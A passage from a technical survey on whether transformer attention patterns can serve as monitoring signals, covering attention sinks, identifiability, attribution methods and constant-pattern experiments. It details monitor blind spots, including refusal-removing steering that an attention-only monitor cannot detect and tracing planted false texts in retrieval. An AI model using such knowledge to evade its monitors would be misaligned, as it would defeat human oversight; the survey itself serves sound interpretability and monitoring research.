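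A monitor can learn to discount attention to the first token, since its position never changes. Sinks elsewhere are harder to interpret, because heavy attention to them can affect the output slightly or substantially, depending on the model's design. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that take both images and text, in which some image tokens become sinks. In models with full attention, these tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction (a cosine of at least 0.98). In Gemma-4, some layers have a sliding window that can't reach the sink in the text. The image sinks in those layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and removing them changed the output's direction substantially (cosines of 0.02 to 0.67).

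Regularities between attention weights and values can also help a monitor. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on scores for how strongly each token acts as a sink. The tokens the detector relied on tended to have large attention outputs, which suggests that the scores mostly picked out the sinks with real influence. A detector can use such a link without access to the value vectors, but it depends on the link holding in new texts and after further training.

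Researchers disagree about whether sinks do anything beyond absorbing attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports an experiment that set the first token's value to zero in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention, and concludes that the value carries no useful semantic information in these heads. Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter. They found that the sink's value vector points slightly against those of other tokens (a cosine of about −0.2), which point slightly the same way as each other. They think the sink cancels a drift that would otherwise build up from many small attention weights.

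Both results could be right. A head with nearly all its weight on the sink outputs very little whether the sink's value is short or zero, while a head with half its weight there has more drift to cancel. When the sink's value cancels drift, more attention on the sink does not always mean a smaller output. Suppose the other tokens' values average +1 along some direction and the sink's value is −0.25. With weight $\alpha$ on the sink, the output along that direction is $(1-\alpha) - 0.25\alpha$, which is zero at a weight of 0.8 and −0.25 at a weight of 1.

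Newer models with gates rely less on attention sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with and without a gate on each head's output. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% with the gate. Someone monitoring the gated model therefore loses the most visible sign that a head is idle.

### Many patterns, one output

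Theorists have studied the reverse problem more. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, on long enough texts, many different sets of attention weights give a head exactly the same output. They call weights identifiable if someone could work them out from the value vectors and the output.

Suppose a head's value vectors have just one entry, and three tokens have the values 1, −1 and 0. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an output of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 0.2. The two sets of weights differ by a multiple of (1, 1, −2), and adding such a multiple changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights.

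The general proof works by counting the directions in which the attention weights can change without changing the output. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d_v$ entries, keeping the output fixed imposes at most $d_v$ conditions on the $n$ weights, and keeping their sum at 1 imposes one more, so at least $n - d_v - 1$ free directions remain. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions leaves them all positive. In Llama-3.1-8B, where $d_v$ is 128, a head at token 8,192 has at least 8,063 free directions.

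Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains "effective attention". In BERT, where $d_v$ is 64, effective attention matched the raw weights exactly on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and less closely as texts got longer. It also lacked the peak on separator tokens that the raw weights show in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

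The proof allows any weights that are positive and sum to 1, but a real head can't produce all of these. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weights must come from products of queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table of scores before the softmax can have at most 64 independent rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews and built 1,000 alternative patterns for each of a sample of reviews. Every alternative needed a table with more independent rows than the head could produce. They still think the weights can be non-unique, but less often than the proof suggests.

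If the keys are also fixed, a row of the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B depends only on the 128 entries of one query. Keeping the output the same imposes 128 conditions on those entries, so normally no continuous range of other patterns gives the same output.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, reply to Brunner and colleagues with "efficient attention". It also removes the part of the weights that has no effect, but keeps the sum at 1. All sets of weights that give the same output then reduce to the same one. In the example with the values 1, −1 and 0, both sets become 0.433, 0.233 and 0.333. In tests on text classifiers with a single attention layer (built on older kinds of network, not transformers), using efficient attention barely changed the predictions.

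Efficient attention can be negative, so it can't always be read as proportions, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that it can. With the same three values and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method gives 0.818, −0.152 and 0.333, and the second number can't be a share of a mixture. Their uniqueness result still holds.

More importantly for monitoring, these proofs are about whether the weights can be recovered from the output, whereas a monitor has the weights and needs to infer something about the output. In the first example of this section, someone who knew both value vectors and the output could recover the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 exactly, so the weights are identifiable. But nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the output was 2.9 or −1.1. Efficient attention doesn't help, and a monitor would need the value vectors to compute it.

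Brunner and colleagues' result bears more directly on the dispute over whether attention explains a model's answers. It also matters for monitors, because a head can produce the same output with two different attention patterns. A monitor that reacts to the difference may raise a false alarm, or it may detect something useful about the queries and keys that the output doesn't contain.

### The strict limit for the current token

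When a model produces a token, nothing that happens after the last layer's attention scores can alter any attention pattern in that step. A monitor that sees only the patterns therefore can't detect how the last layer's value vectors and $W_O$, the last MLP layer, or the output matrix that scores the vocabulary affect that token.

Suppose two copies of Llama-3.1-8B differ only in the output matrix, where the entries for "yes" and "no" are swapped. Given the same prompt, the copies produce identical attention patterns in all 1,024 heads, but one is about to answer "yes" and the other "no". Any monitor that uses only attention patterns must therefore give both copies the same score.

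What earlier layers compute may affect the attention patterns of later heads. In a hybrid model, the patterns don't show what the model computes after the last softmax layer's patterns, so more of the computation is hidden if the model ends with several linear-attention layers.

A monitor could learn to predict a model's answer from its attention patterns even though the patterns don't fully determine it. The middle layers may already have computed the answer, with the last MLP only making it more probable. Later heads could then attend differently depending on the answer, and the monitor could learn from those differences. But if someone retrained only the last MLP so that the model gave a different answer, the patterns for the same input would stay the same and the monitor would still predict the old answer.

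The chosen token affects later attention patterns, so the monitor can learn something about the last layer's computation from them, but a reader of the text sees the same token. Suppose the last MLP raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.55 to 0.99, and the model would have written "Lima" either way. The later steps then have the same inputs in both cases, so the difference in confidence doesn't appear in any pattern. A monitor that also received the token probabilities would see it.

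## Whether attention shows which tokens mattered

Attention patterns don't determine a model's output, but they might show which tokens the output depended on. That would help an auditor check, for example, whether an applicant's name affected a model's hiring recommendation. The simplest method is to look for the tokens that received the most attention. Researchers have disagreed about this method since 2019.

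An explanation is faithful if it reports what influenced the output, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, give the example of a network that classifies a film review as negative and attends strongly to "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The attention to "waste" is a plausible explanation because a human reader would probably pick the same word. But it would look just as convincing if the network had instead relied on the reviewer's remark about leaving the theater.

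Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires measuring how the output depends on each word. One way is to delete the word and run the network again (leave-one-out). Another is to calculate a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in the word's vector.

### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should meet two conditions:

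1. They should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients and leave-one-out.
2. Different weights should lead to a different prediction. Otherwise, the alternative weights would explain the prediction as well as the real ones do.

Most of their networks were BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then mixes these vectors into one, and a final layer turns that vector into a prediction.

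They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank all the words in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For the film review, τ between attention and gradients was 0.29. If there are no ties, the two measures put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Across datasets, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. On most datasets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

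The agreement with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler networks that process each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the weaker agreement. Its vector for "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so heavy attention to that position doesn't necessarily mean the word itself mattered.

They tested the other condition in two ways. One was a permutation test, in which they shuffled a text's attention weights among its words 100 times, left everything else unchanged, and measured the median change in the model's prediction. That change was only 0.006 for the film review. In many texts, shuffling made little difference even though one word had received most of the attention.

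In the adversarial test, an optimiser searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Every dataset had many texts with such alternatives. The main exceptions were in a set of hospital notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the answer and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

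For example, suppose a BiLSTM has already encoded a review's overall sentiment in every word's vector before the attention layer. Suppose also that the final layer would compute scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7 from three of these vectors individually. Any weighted average of the three then has a score between −4.7 and −4.5, which corresponds to a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Shifting attention among those words would therefore barely change the prediction.

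### Objections and a third set of experiments

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting mainly to the adversarial test. Jain and Wallace had optimised new attention weights separately for each text. A network computes its weights from the text with learned parameters, so perhaps no trained network would produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire networks to copy the original's predictions with attention weights as different from the original's as possible. The weights shifted less than they had in the original test.

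They also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false. On some datasets, networks that weighted every word equally did about as well as networks with learned attention. Shuffling the weights on a task that doesn't need attention can't show much about whether attention explains predictions on tasks that do.

Wiegreffe and Pinter did less to dispute the weak correlations with gradients. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients are not a ground truth, so a low correlation could reflect a flaw in either measure. As a different test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave a BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The simpler network classified texts better with these weights than with equal or adversarial ones, so the learned weights do pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the weights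 are faithful, though, because the original network may have relied on other words.

Serrano and Smith (2019) set individual attention weights to zero and checked whether the classification changed. Removing the largest weight usually didn't change it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarizes the main result as showing that attention weights predict the effect of removing them, but gradients predict it better.

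These experiments were mostly on recurrent networks such as BiLSTMs, with attention close to the output, so the dispute is outdated as evidence about current language models. But transformer layers also mix information between positions, so by the middle of the network a token's vector contains information about much more than that token.

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) split the final vector of a small transformer, OPT-125M, into a part for each input token. They then measured how much the probability of the next word fell without each part. This measure correlated only weakly with attention averaged over the heads of a layer. The correlation was highest in the first layer, where attention has not yet mixed information between tokens.

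Developers can also train a model to put little attention on words it still relies on.

### Learning which heads to trust

Some attention heads are much more informative than others about what influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this fact to build a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2). They count a piece of text as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to write the same answer.

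The direct way to measure influence is ablation. One removes a random half of the pieces, records the new probability of the answer, repeats this with other random halves, and fits a linear regression that gives each piece a score. This takes dozens of runs of the model, and the scores apply only to that one answer. AT2 instead learns one coefficient for each head and uses the same coefficients for every text. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

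$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar a_h(s),$$

where $\bar a_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient.

Suppose a model with two heads reads two passages. Head A follows the content and puts 0.50 of its attention on passage 1 and 0.05 on passage 2. Head B mostly attends to punctuation and puts 0.10 on passage 1 and 0.60 on passage 2. Averaging the two heads gives 0.30 for passage 1 and 0.325 for passage 2, so passage 2 appears slightly more important. Summing them with coefficients of 1 for head A and 0.1 for head B gives 0.51 and 0.11, so passage 1 appears more important.

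To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, or 64,000 runs of the model. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted the results. Once trained, AT2 needs no further ablations. Even when it has to recompute the attention weights, it takes less than half as long as one run of the model, whereas ablation needs at least 32 runs to do about as well. AT2 therefore saves as much computation as its training used after roughly 2,000 explanations.

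The evaluation of AT2 used 400 examples from each of several datasets. It measured how much less likely the answer became without the five highest-scoring pieces, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 did about as well as running many ablations on each example, and better than both gradients and plain averaging in every comparison. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model.

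One question asked for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. A head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances in the passage, 27, 21 and 25 yards, but plain averaging gave its highest score to a token that seemed unrelated to the answer.

The coefficients also worked on new kinds of text. AT2 did about as well after training on a general collection of instructions as after training on the task itself. It could also trace a reasoning model's final answer to particular sentences in the model's written reasoning.

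AT2 is the best evidence that attention patterns contain usable information about influence. Once trained, it uses only attention weights and the boundaries between pieces of text, but its training required the ablations to determine which heads to use. Because it adds up separate scores, it also can't represent how pieces of text interact. Suppose two passages each state the answer, which has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if both are missing. The best-fitting linear scores for the drop in probability are 0.4 for each passage. These scores correctly predict a drop of 0.8 when both passages are removed, but they predict a drop of 0.4 when only one is removed, and the actual drop is zero.

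Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit. A model attends to words that help it predict all the likely next words, not only the one it writes. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it may attend to words that support "dog" even when it writes "cat".

### Other ways to summarise attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two more weaknesses of plain averaging. Most of the attention on a passage falls on a few tokens, often full stops, so averaging over all its tokens dilutes the signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same answer. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, a head gives them equal weights, so none can receive more than $1/m$.

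AttnTrace averages only the most attended tokens in each passage and repeats this on random subsets of the passages, so that similar passages compete less often. The test used a system that answers questions from texts it retrieves from a database, where an attacker had planted five false texts for each question. On one dataset, 95% of the passages AttnTrace picked out were false, compared with 80% for TracLLM, an ablation method. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer and TracLLM more than 100. AttnTrace also outperformed AT2, possibly because the most useful heads differ between tasks. However, AttnTrace has to run the model on altered inputs, and it starts from an output that someone already knows is bad.

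Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score tokens by how consistently they receive the maximum attention across layers. They report that this method is about as faithful as more complex ones, needs no learned coefficients and uses 22% less graphics memory. Plain averaging therefore does poorly partly because of the averaging rather than because of attention itself.

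Methods that use more than the attention weights still outperform simple summaries of them. Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from mathematics problems in order of importance and measured the rise in perplexity. Their contribution weights, which include the lengths and directions of value vectors, identified the important tokens better than raw attention did at every removal rate and in every model tested. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a method tracing influence back through the whole network was more faithful than last-layer attention, average attention and attention rollout, which multiplies the patterns of successive layers together.

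### A head that points to the answer

A single attention head may be enough to show which tokens mattered when a model copies its answer from a document. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry out this task. They edited passages to make the source of an answer clear. One passage placed Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so a model that answered "New York" must have used the passage. In other passages they replaced the answer with a dash, which forced the model to rely on what it had learned in training.

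They then replaced the outputs of individual heads and MLP layers with outputs from an unrelated passage and measured how far the answer's probability fell. About ten heads accounted for most of the effect when the model answered from the passage. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads, and MLP layers mattered more consistently.

A few of the heads for answering from the passage attended sharply to the location of the answer. Basu and colleagues used one of these heads to cite sources, by taking the span it attended to most as the model wrote each word of its answer. This worked better than asking the model for a citation or using gradients. It was less accurate when the answer had to combine several facts. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.59 on questions that needed one step to 0.43 on those that needed five.

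When the model answered from memory, the same head still attended strongly to the answer's place in the passage, which in those cases was the dash. The head's attention shows where the passage's answer would be, whether or not the model uses it. A citation based on this head could therefore look plausible but be unfaithful, and a monitor that used only this head would be least reliable when the model didn't use its source.

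When Basu and colleagues increased the attention on the answer's location in the passage in three important layers, the model used the passage for 92% of the questions it had been answering from memory. When they instead removed the direct contribution of the main MLP layers for memory, it did so for 68%. Attention and MLP layers both affect which source the model uses, so even a head that attends to the right place may not determine the source.

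### Finding the right cell in a table

Tables make it easy to check whether attention falls on the relevant tokens, because the answer to a lookup question is in a known cell. Wang, Qin and colleagues found in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) that attention is spread over the whole table in the early layers and concentrates on relevant cells in the middle layers. For the question "which nation won the most gold medals?", attention in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B was concentrated on the cell "China" and the column heading "Gold".

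They then examined 200 lookup questions and listed the 20 most attended cells in layers 10 to 15.

| Result on lookup questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The most attended cells matched the model's answer | 53.0% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy when these layers attended to the correct cell | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrong answers in which these layers missed the correct cell | 52.8% | 74.4% |

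In about half the cases, even a list of 20 cells didn't match what the model wrote. Attending to the right cell didn't ensure a right answer either, since the middle layers attended to the correct cell in 47% of Llama's errors and 26% of Qwen's, and something went wrong elsewhere. These figures are for a simple ranking of cells, and learned coefficients for each head, as in AT2, might well do better.

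Attention to the table was necessary. Wang and colleagues blocked it in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters reduced accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. The last quarter mattered less in models based on Llama. One of these, TAMA, lost 58.8 points when they blocked the first quarter and 6.5 when they blocked the last. In the Qwen models, blocking any quarter greatly reduced accuracy. A monitor developed on one family of models may therefore need to use different layers in another.

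### What a faithful map would tell a monitor

If a better version of AT2 gave every token a score that matched its true effect on the output, a monitor could check whether an answer depended on the supplied document, whether an instruction hidden in a web page affected an agent's next action, or whether a hiring recommendation depended on the applicant's name. These checks would be useful, and running them wouldn't require knowing what the heads do.

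A low score would still be hard to interpret. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) show in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can support an answer without affecting it, because the model would have given the same answer anyway. They trained three models further on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then asked them questions with six passages as context, three from that collection and three based on texts the models had not been trained on.

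Four attribution methods could not usefully identify which passages contained knowledge the model already had. The best was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods were not designed for this task, so Trinh and colleagues had to use a threshold to convert the methods' scores into labels, but changing the threshold did not help. The further training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest within the same set.

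Trinh and colleagues didn't test AT2, but it should have the same problem. It learns to imitate the effects of removing text, and removing a passage doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If an answer comes entirely from the model's parameters, the map may highlight only the question, and it would look much the same whether the model recalled the fact correctly or made it up.

A map of influence also doesn't show what the model did with the tokens. For "The capital of Peru is", even a perfectly faithful map could highlight "capital" and "Peru" whether the model had learned to answer "Lima" or "Cusco".

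## Behaviour that survives when the pattern is held fixed

One way to find out whether a behaviour needs attention patterns is to stop the patterns from varying. An experimenter replaces each head's attention weights with constants, so that token 20 attends to token 7 equally strongly in every text, and checks what the model can still do. In the notation used earlier, the head's output becomes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} c_{ij}\,(x_jW_VW_O),$$

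where $c_{ij}$ depends only on the positions $i$ and $j$. The output still depends on the text, because the head still reads each token's vector $x_j$. But the pattern is now the same for every text of a given length. If a behaviour persists, it did not need the pattern to respond to the text, and a monitor reading the constant pattern would learn nothing about the input.

That conclusion holds for the altered model. In the original model, the patterns still vary and may correlate with a behaviour they don't cause, as in the invented bank example. A monitor can then still detect the behaviour from the patterns, but it relies on side effects of a computation that happens elsewhere.

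The size of the causal share depends on the baseline. A natural definition is

$$\text{causal share} = \frac{S_\text{normal}-S_\text{constant}}{S_\text{normal}-S_\text{floor}},$$

where $S$ is the model's score and the floor is what it would score without the relevant ability. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and 80% with constant patterns. It has lost 11% of its score, but guessing would give 50%, so it has lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

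Experiments that hold the pattern fixed can overstate the importance of attention if the model isn't retrained, because the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training and may fail for that reason alone. If the model is retrained, the experiments can understate it, because other parts of the model can learn to do what attention did before.

### Average patterns in older encoders

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, ran this test on BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over many texts. They did not change the models' parameters, but trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors for each of six tasks.

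Holding every attention pattern constant lowered scores by 8% on average. Fixing only the half of the heads that depended least on the input usually lowered scores little or not at all. The models with the highest original scores lost the most, which suggests that better models make more use of attention that varies with the input.

The 8% drop is measured relative to a score of zero, which is the wrong floor because the classifier can do a good deal without attention. Hassid and colleagues also set the patterns to zero, which removes the heads' contribution entirely. Their scores for the smaller RoBERTa model let us calculate how much of that contribution came from variation in the patterns.

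| Task | Normal | Average pattern | Heads removed | Share of the heads' contribution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 42% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 9% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% |

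The percentages are rough, especially for paraphrases, where the heads add only 0.05, but the causal share still differs a lot between tasks. To label names and parts of speech, a model mostly needs the neighbouring words, which are in the same relative positions in every text. About 90% of the average patterns put weight on the token itself and its neighbours. Comparing two sentences requires finding the corresponding words, whose positions vary from text to text.

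Constant patterns did more damage when the models filled in missing words, the task they were originally trained on. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, so perplexity roughly tripled or quadrupled. Hassid and colleagues think these models are too specialised in that task to cope with the change. They point to ELECTRA, a similar model with different training, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at the task from the start, so it had less room to get worse. The larger drop in performance on this task may therefore also mean that predicting an exact word depends more on varying attention than classifying texts does.

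### Models trained with random attention

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small language models of the Llama design from scratch, along with three altered versions:

- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else.
- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else.
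- MixiT gives each head a fixed table of random numbers instead of a pattern, and trains everything else.

Frozen-QK's query and key matrices are random and stay fixed, but its attention patterns still depend on the input, because the score $s_{ij}$ contains the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. Training can change those vectors. Suppose they have one entry each and the query and key matrices are the numbers 0.5 and −2, so the score is $-x_ix_j$. If training moves one token's vector to 1 and another's to −3, the first token gives the other a score of 3 and itself a score of −1, so it puts 98% of its attention on the other token. Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK even develops induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

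In MixiT, the table contains no $x$ at all. It is therefore the only one of the three in which the pattern carries zero information about the text. (Some of its weights are negative, so they aren't proportions, though they still sum to 1 for each token.)

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
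| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Bracket matching | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Log perplexity, Wikitext (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, Fineweb-edu (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The retrieval task lists up to 30 key-value pairs, then repeats one key, and the model must give its value. Picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time, so MixiT, which scored 11.24%, didn't learn to look anything up. The k-hop task chains several such look-ups, and MixiT scored about 50% on it. Frozen-MLP, whose attention is trained, scored 100% on retrieval and 99.89% on k-hop.

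MixiT did as well as the standard model on addition, bracket matching and sentiment. In the addition task, both numbers always have ten digits, so corresponding digits are always in the same places. The bracket task uses only one kind of bracket and asks whether a sequence is balanced, so the model only has to count opening and closing brackets, which it can do with a fixed pattern. In the bracket models that Sharma, Dawes and Raval studied, however, blocking the link to the matching bracket cut accuracy by 0.967. Two tasks described as bracket matching can therefore have causal shares near 0% and near 100%.

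MixiT also did fairly well at memorising. When Dong and colleagues trained the models to memorise arbitrary pairs, the standard model stored 2.98 bits per trained parameter, Frozen-QK 2.25, MixiT 2.18 and Frozen-MLP 1.13. Training the MLP layers mattered most, and letting the pattern vary with the input, as Frozen-QK does, added almost nothing over MixiT. Anyone monitoring a model for facts recalled from training therefore can't assume that the attention pattern played a part in the recall.

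Ordinary text falls between these extremes. If the logarithms are natural, the Wikitext figures correspond to perplexities of about 16 for the standard model, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. MixiT had learned a lot about English, but its perplexity was more than twice the standard model's.

Dong and colleagues prove that a single layer of Frozen-QK can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier tokens, given enough heads. They argue that MixiT can't because its mixing step is linear, but its MLP layers aren't linear. A fixed pattern could in principle carry every token to the last position, where a large enough MLP could do the look-up. MixiT's failure at retrieval is therefore better evidence about what models of this size learn in practice than about what is possible. The models that Dong and colleagues trained on ordinary text had at most 12 layers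 and read 256 tokens at a time, and models probably need to look up more in longer texts.

### Constant patterns in larger decoders

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (*Deconstructing Attention*, 2025) trained decoder language models with about 500 million parameters. In one version, the queries and keys came from random vectors, and in another they came from a fixed text, so the attention patterns never depended on the input. Both models kept over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks.

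That is less than it sounds, because guessing would score 39.9% on those tasks. A model that fell from 50% to 46% would have kept 92% of its accuracy but only about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Models with constant patterns also did worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from the wider context. A version whose patterns depended on the input's words, but not on their context, scored about 2 points higher. When Xue and colleagues used standard attention in every other layer, the models often matched fully standard ones. A few varying patterns may therefore be enough to match standard performance, and a monitor would have to read those.

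Some heads' attention patterns barely vary between texts. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained decoders normally up to the halfway point, then picked the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least. They fixed those patterns at their averages and continued training. Perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention in a model with 124 million parameters, and 0.51% higher in one with a billion. When they picked the heads at random, the increase in the smaller model nearly doubled. The low-variance heads were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely.

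These heads still contribute to the model's predictions. In the smaller model, fixing their attention patterns gave lower perplexity than removing the heads, for the same amount of training text. The heads move useful content in proportions that hardly change, so a monitor that sees only attention patterns would get little information from them, even in an unaltered model.

An experiment without retraining suggests that late layers depend less on earlier tokens. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) took four language models and replaced the earlier tokens' residual-stream vectors with random ones at a chosen layer. In the last 30–50% of layers this often had little effect on performance, while in earlier layers it could reduce performance to chance. They conclude that a model first gathers information from other tokens and then processes it mainly within each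 token. The replacement changes both keys and values, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention pattern. But where performance doesn't drop, precise attention to earlier tokens can't have been necessary. The boundary differs between models and tasks. When Wang, Qin and colleagues blocked attention to a table in any one quarter of the layers, Qwen models lost much of their accuracy.

### Freezing only the response to a change

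A less drastic experiment lets the patterns depend on the prompt but stops them from reacting to one change. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) applied this to steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, in *What Drives Representation Steering?* Their vector represents refusal. Subtracting it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

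For each new token, they ran the model without steering and saved all its attention weights. They then ran it on the same text with steering, but substituted the saved weights in every layer. In another version, they substituted the saved value vectors instead. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which steering got past the model's refusal.

| What could not respond to steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
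|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary steering) | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| Attention patterns | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Value vectors | 6% | 25% | 33% |

Across harmful and harmless requests, freezing the attention patterns weakened steering by 8.83 percentage points on average, and freezing the values weakened it by 64 points. Steering therefore changes behaviour mostly through the values and only slightly through where the heads attend.

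With the patterns frozen, an attention-only monitor receives the same input as it would from an unsteered model reading the same text. It can't detect that steering has disabled refusals, even though the model now complies with about 70% of harmful requests. In ordinary steering the patterns can change, and a monitor might detect the change, but the behaviour doesn't depend on it. The models still need attention to read the request, so these results don't mean that refusal as a whole has a causal share of 9%.

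The result also depends on where the change enters. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steers a model by altering its queries, and finds that keeping attention nearly unchanged suppresses most of the effect. This is expected because a head's queries can affect its output only through its pattern. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), freezing the outputs of attention layers 29 to 41 removed a model's ability to report that someone was steering it. Those outputs combine patterns with values, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

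### Attention transfer

Experiments on image models give the best evidence that attention patterns hold much of what a network has learned. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used a "teacher" that had learned to fill in missing patches and a "student" of the same size that started with random parameters. The student used the teacher's attention patterns for every image and learned everything else itself. The patterns were all it received from the teacher, and unlike those in MixiT, they varied from image to image.

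The student classified 85.1% of test images correctly, compared with 83.0% for a network trained from scratch and 85.7% for the teacher after further training on the task. Copying the patterns therefore recovered 77.8% of the benefit of the teacher's earlier training. A variant called attention distillation, in which the student computes its own patterns but training pushes them towards the teacher's, recovered all of the benefit. Copying patterns from an untrained teacher reduced accuracy to 72.7%, so the gain came from what the teacher had learned.

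The 77.8% is a share of a 2.7-percentage-point gap, not of the student's whole ability to recognise images. The student still learned its values and MLP layers from a large set of labelled images. Li and colleagues found that its internal representations differed from the teacher's about as much as those of a network trained from scratch. Two trained networks can therefore use the same attention patterns to combine quite different content.

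The benefit shrank when the teacher had learned from other kinds of images. With a teacher trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the student reached 83.1%, barely more than a model trained from scratch. Training the teacher further gave 85.2%.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. Transfer helped in seven families and hurt in four, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2. In their version of attention copying, the student receives the teacher's attention matrices rather than its patterns, so distillation is the cleaner test of the patterns. In a short training run, a student trained from scratch scored 63.1%. Distillation from DeiT raised this to 75.6%, while distillation from DINOv2 lowered it to 61.7%.

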